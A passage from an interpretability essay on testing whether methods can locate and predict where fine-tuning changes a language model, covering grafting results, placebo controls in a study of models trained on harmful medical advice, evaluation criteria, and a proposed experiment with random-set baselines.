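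As before, freezing p and q doesn't stop the model from reaching the target. Reverting them removes 0.90 of the 4-point gain, and transplanting their changes produces the same 0.90. The two figures agree because the branches' contributions add. In a transformer, one head's change may be useful only if a later layer has learned to use it. Reverting the head could then destroy the new behaviour, even though transplanting its change alone would have no effect. If either of two sets of changes is enough to produce the behaviour, reverting one set has no effect but transplanting it produces the behaviour. Noising and denoising can differ in the same way.

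Transplanting has a longer history under the name grafting. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting paraphrases. They then searched for the smallest set of weight changes that would transfer each skill. They started with the weights that had changed most and adjusted the selection by gradient descent on the task. Transplanting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01% of the model, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy.

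Like the faithfulness figures for the box task, though, this share includes what the model could do before fine-tuning. A fairer figure is the share of the gain:

(accuracy_graft − accuracy_before) / (accuracy_after − accuracy_before)

On QNLI, a yes-or-no task about whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model reached 88.0% accuracy and the graft reached 84.7%, or 96% of that. If the original model was guessing and scored 50%, the graft recovered 34.7 of the 38 points gained by fine-tuning, or 91%.

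That is still impressive for so few weights. At such small sizes, the weights that had moved most did much worse than the learned set, so the size of a change was a poor guide to its importance. Panigrahi and colleagues also went back to the original model and trained only the weights in the learned set, which gave 87.4% on QNLI. But using labelled examples to choose 8,500 weights out of about 100 million is itself a form of training. The learned set also came from the fine-tuned model, and Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether anyone could find it in the original one.

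Their result also depended on the optimizer. These small grafts worked after training with plain gradient descent. After training on a single task with AdamW, they worked only if the researchers added a penalty that kept most weight changes near zero. The original weights and the data were the same in both cases, so a measurement that leaves out the optimizer can't predict whether the change will be concentrated or spread out.

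To test a prediction, the researcher has to take the mask from the original model and keep it fixed. The researcher trains the whole model once, transplants the changes in the predicted components, and repeats the transplant with 99 matched random sets of components. Transplanting and reverting need no further training, so 99 comparisons are practical even for a fairly large model.

### Tasks where the prediction should fail

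A method that always names the same components will look accurate if researchers test it only on training that affects them. Tests therefore also need cases where the correct prediction is no change. Ciaperoni and colleagues used a placebo, a second model fine-tuned in the same way on data that shouldn't cause the behaviour change being studied. In their main case, they tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 93 prompts describing medical emergencies. The original model recommended urgent care in 29.0% of its answers, the model trained on harmful advice in 10.8%, and a placebo trained on correct medical advice in 36.6%. The placebo's rate was not significantly different from the original's, so the fall came from the harmful content rather than from medical fine-tuning in general.

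The evidence for where the change occurred is weaker. The activations had changed most at layer 22 of 24. Restoring the original activations there raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations from 10.8% to 22.6%, while restoring them at layer 3 left it at 7.5%. But the 21 fine-tuned layers after layer 3 can bring the harmful behaviour back, whereas only two layers follow layer 22, so a neighbouring layer such as 20 or 21 would have been a better control. Ciaperoni and colleagues also applied the patch to the placebo model, whose rate fell from 36.6% to 28.0%, and take the lack of a rise as a sign that the effect is specific to the harmful training. But a patch that simply restored the original model's behaviour would also lower the placebo model's rate, since it would move both models towards the original rate of 29.0%.

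In another experiment, adding "but it's probably something serious" to the prompts made the original Llama-3.1-8B recommend urgent care significantly more often, but hardly affected the model trained on harmful advice. A placebo model trained on creative writing didn't respond significantly either, so the experiment doesn't show that the harmful advice in particular made the model insensitive to such warnings. The effect of the added words differed between the two fine-tuned models by only 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −12.9 to 7.5.

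A method also needs to be tested on a case where it should succeed, or its failures mean little. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorized answer after another. Ablation confirmed that the two behaviours used different components, and the circuit search found the difference. Localization methods can be tested in the same way on knowledge planted in known weights, as in LACUNA.

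Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten criteria for explaining why a model's behaviour has shifted.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | The same prompts, settings and measures for both models |
| Localization | Named layers, heads or circuits |
| Contrastive relevance | Differences that go with the behavioural shift, not ones that also appear without it |
| Robustness | The same result with paraphrased prompts and new training seeds |
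| Specificity | A placebo that separates this training from training in general |
| Causal verifiability | An intervention that changes the behaviour |
| Operability | A practical way to reverse the shift without much other damage |
| Onset localization | The checkpoint at which the cause first appears |
| Traceability | Records of the data, prompts and settings |
| Calibrated claims | A clear separation of correlation from causal evidence |

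These criteria cover much of what earlier circuit comparisons left out, especially the placebo. However, they are standards for explaining a change that has already happened, so a method could meet all ten without predicting anything.

### A proposed experiment

The following proposed experiment would test all four claims on one open model of about a billion parameters. It would need nearly 1,200 short training runs, most of them for the random sets.

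**Data.** The researchers would write 2,000 examples of each of five kinds:

- correct two-digit sums;
- the same sums with every answer one too high;
- the same questions, answered by repeating the first number;
- correct capital cities;
- capital cities with the answers swapped between countries.

Researchers would mix each of the five kinds of training data with ordinary text so that it makes up 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a dataset, which gives 20 datasets. The model should start with 30% to 70% accuracy on sums, so that it has a circuit to find and room to improve. It would write its own answers instead of choosing from a list.

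**Measurements before training.** The researchers would first check the search method on a copy of the model with facts planted in known weights. They would then search for the addition circuit 100 times on resampled prompts and take the 5% of components with the highest average scores as the located set. They would record every component's type, layer, size and gradient norm, and draw 99 random sets that match the located set on all four. Finally, they would publish the sets, the settings and the pass marks.

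**Training.** On the dataset made up entirely of correct sums, they would train:

1. all the weights;
2. the located set only;
3. each of the 99 random sets;
4. two simple rivals of the same size, one with the largest gradients and one from the last layers.

The researchers would train each option with the same three seeds and the same three learning rates, and use separate validation questions to choose between the rates. After training all the weights, they would ablate, revert and transplant the located set and every random set. They would also train the located set and 19 of the random sets on capital cities. If the components located for sums outperform the random sets there too, they are easy to train whatever the task.

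For the forecasting test, the researchers would also fine-tune the model three times on each of the 20 datasets with all weights trainable. They would measure the changes in accuracy on sums, sums written in words, subtraction, capital cities and the continents of countries. They would start with the 12 datasets that contain no sums and fit two regressions to the results. The simpler regression would use starting accuracy, the share of special examples in the dataset, and how closely the dataset's gradient matches the gradient for the behaviour in question. The other would add the same gradient match computed only over the components located for that behaviour. The researchers would publish both regressions' forecasts for the eight datasets with sums before training on those datasets.

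| Claim | Result that counts for it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | After free training, ablating the located set costs more accuracy on sums than ablating any random set | Ablating it costs no more than ablating a typical random set |
| Place of change | Reverting the located changes loses more of the gain, and transplanting them restores more, than for any random set | Typical random sets do as well on both |
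| Guidance | Training the located set gives a higher average accuracy on sums and capitals than any random set or simple rival | The located set scores like a typical random set, or a simple rival does as well |
| Forecast | Adding the located components gives a positive ΔR² on the eight new datasets, and a larger one than adding any of 99 matched random choices | ΔR² is zero or negative, or typical random choices do as well |

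Beating all 99 random sets gives p = 0.01 for each claim, so the chance of any false success among the four claims is at most about 4%. A located set that beats 95 of the 99 has p = 0.05, which would be inconclusive.

The effect of training on sums with answers one too high is the hardest to forecast. These sums use the same questions as the correct sums, and so the same located components, but training on them should lower accuracy instead of raising it. Because both sets share a format and usually the tens digit of the answer, their gradients will be partly similar, and a forecast based on those gradients could easily get the direction of the accuracy change wrong.
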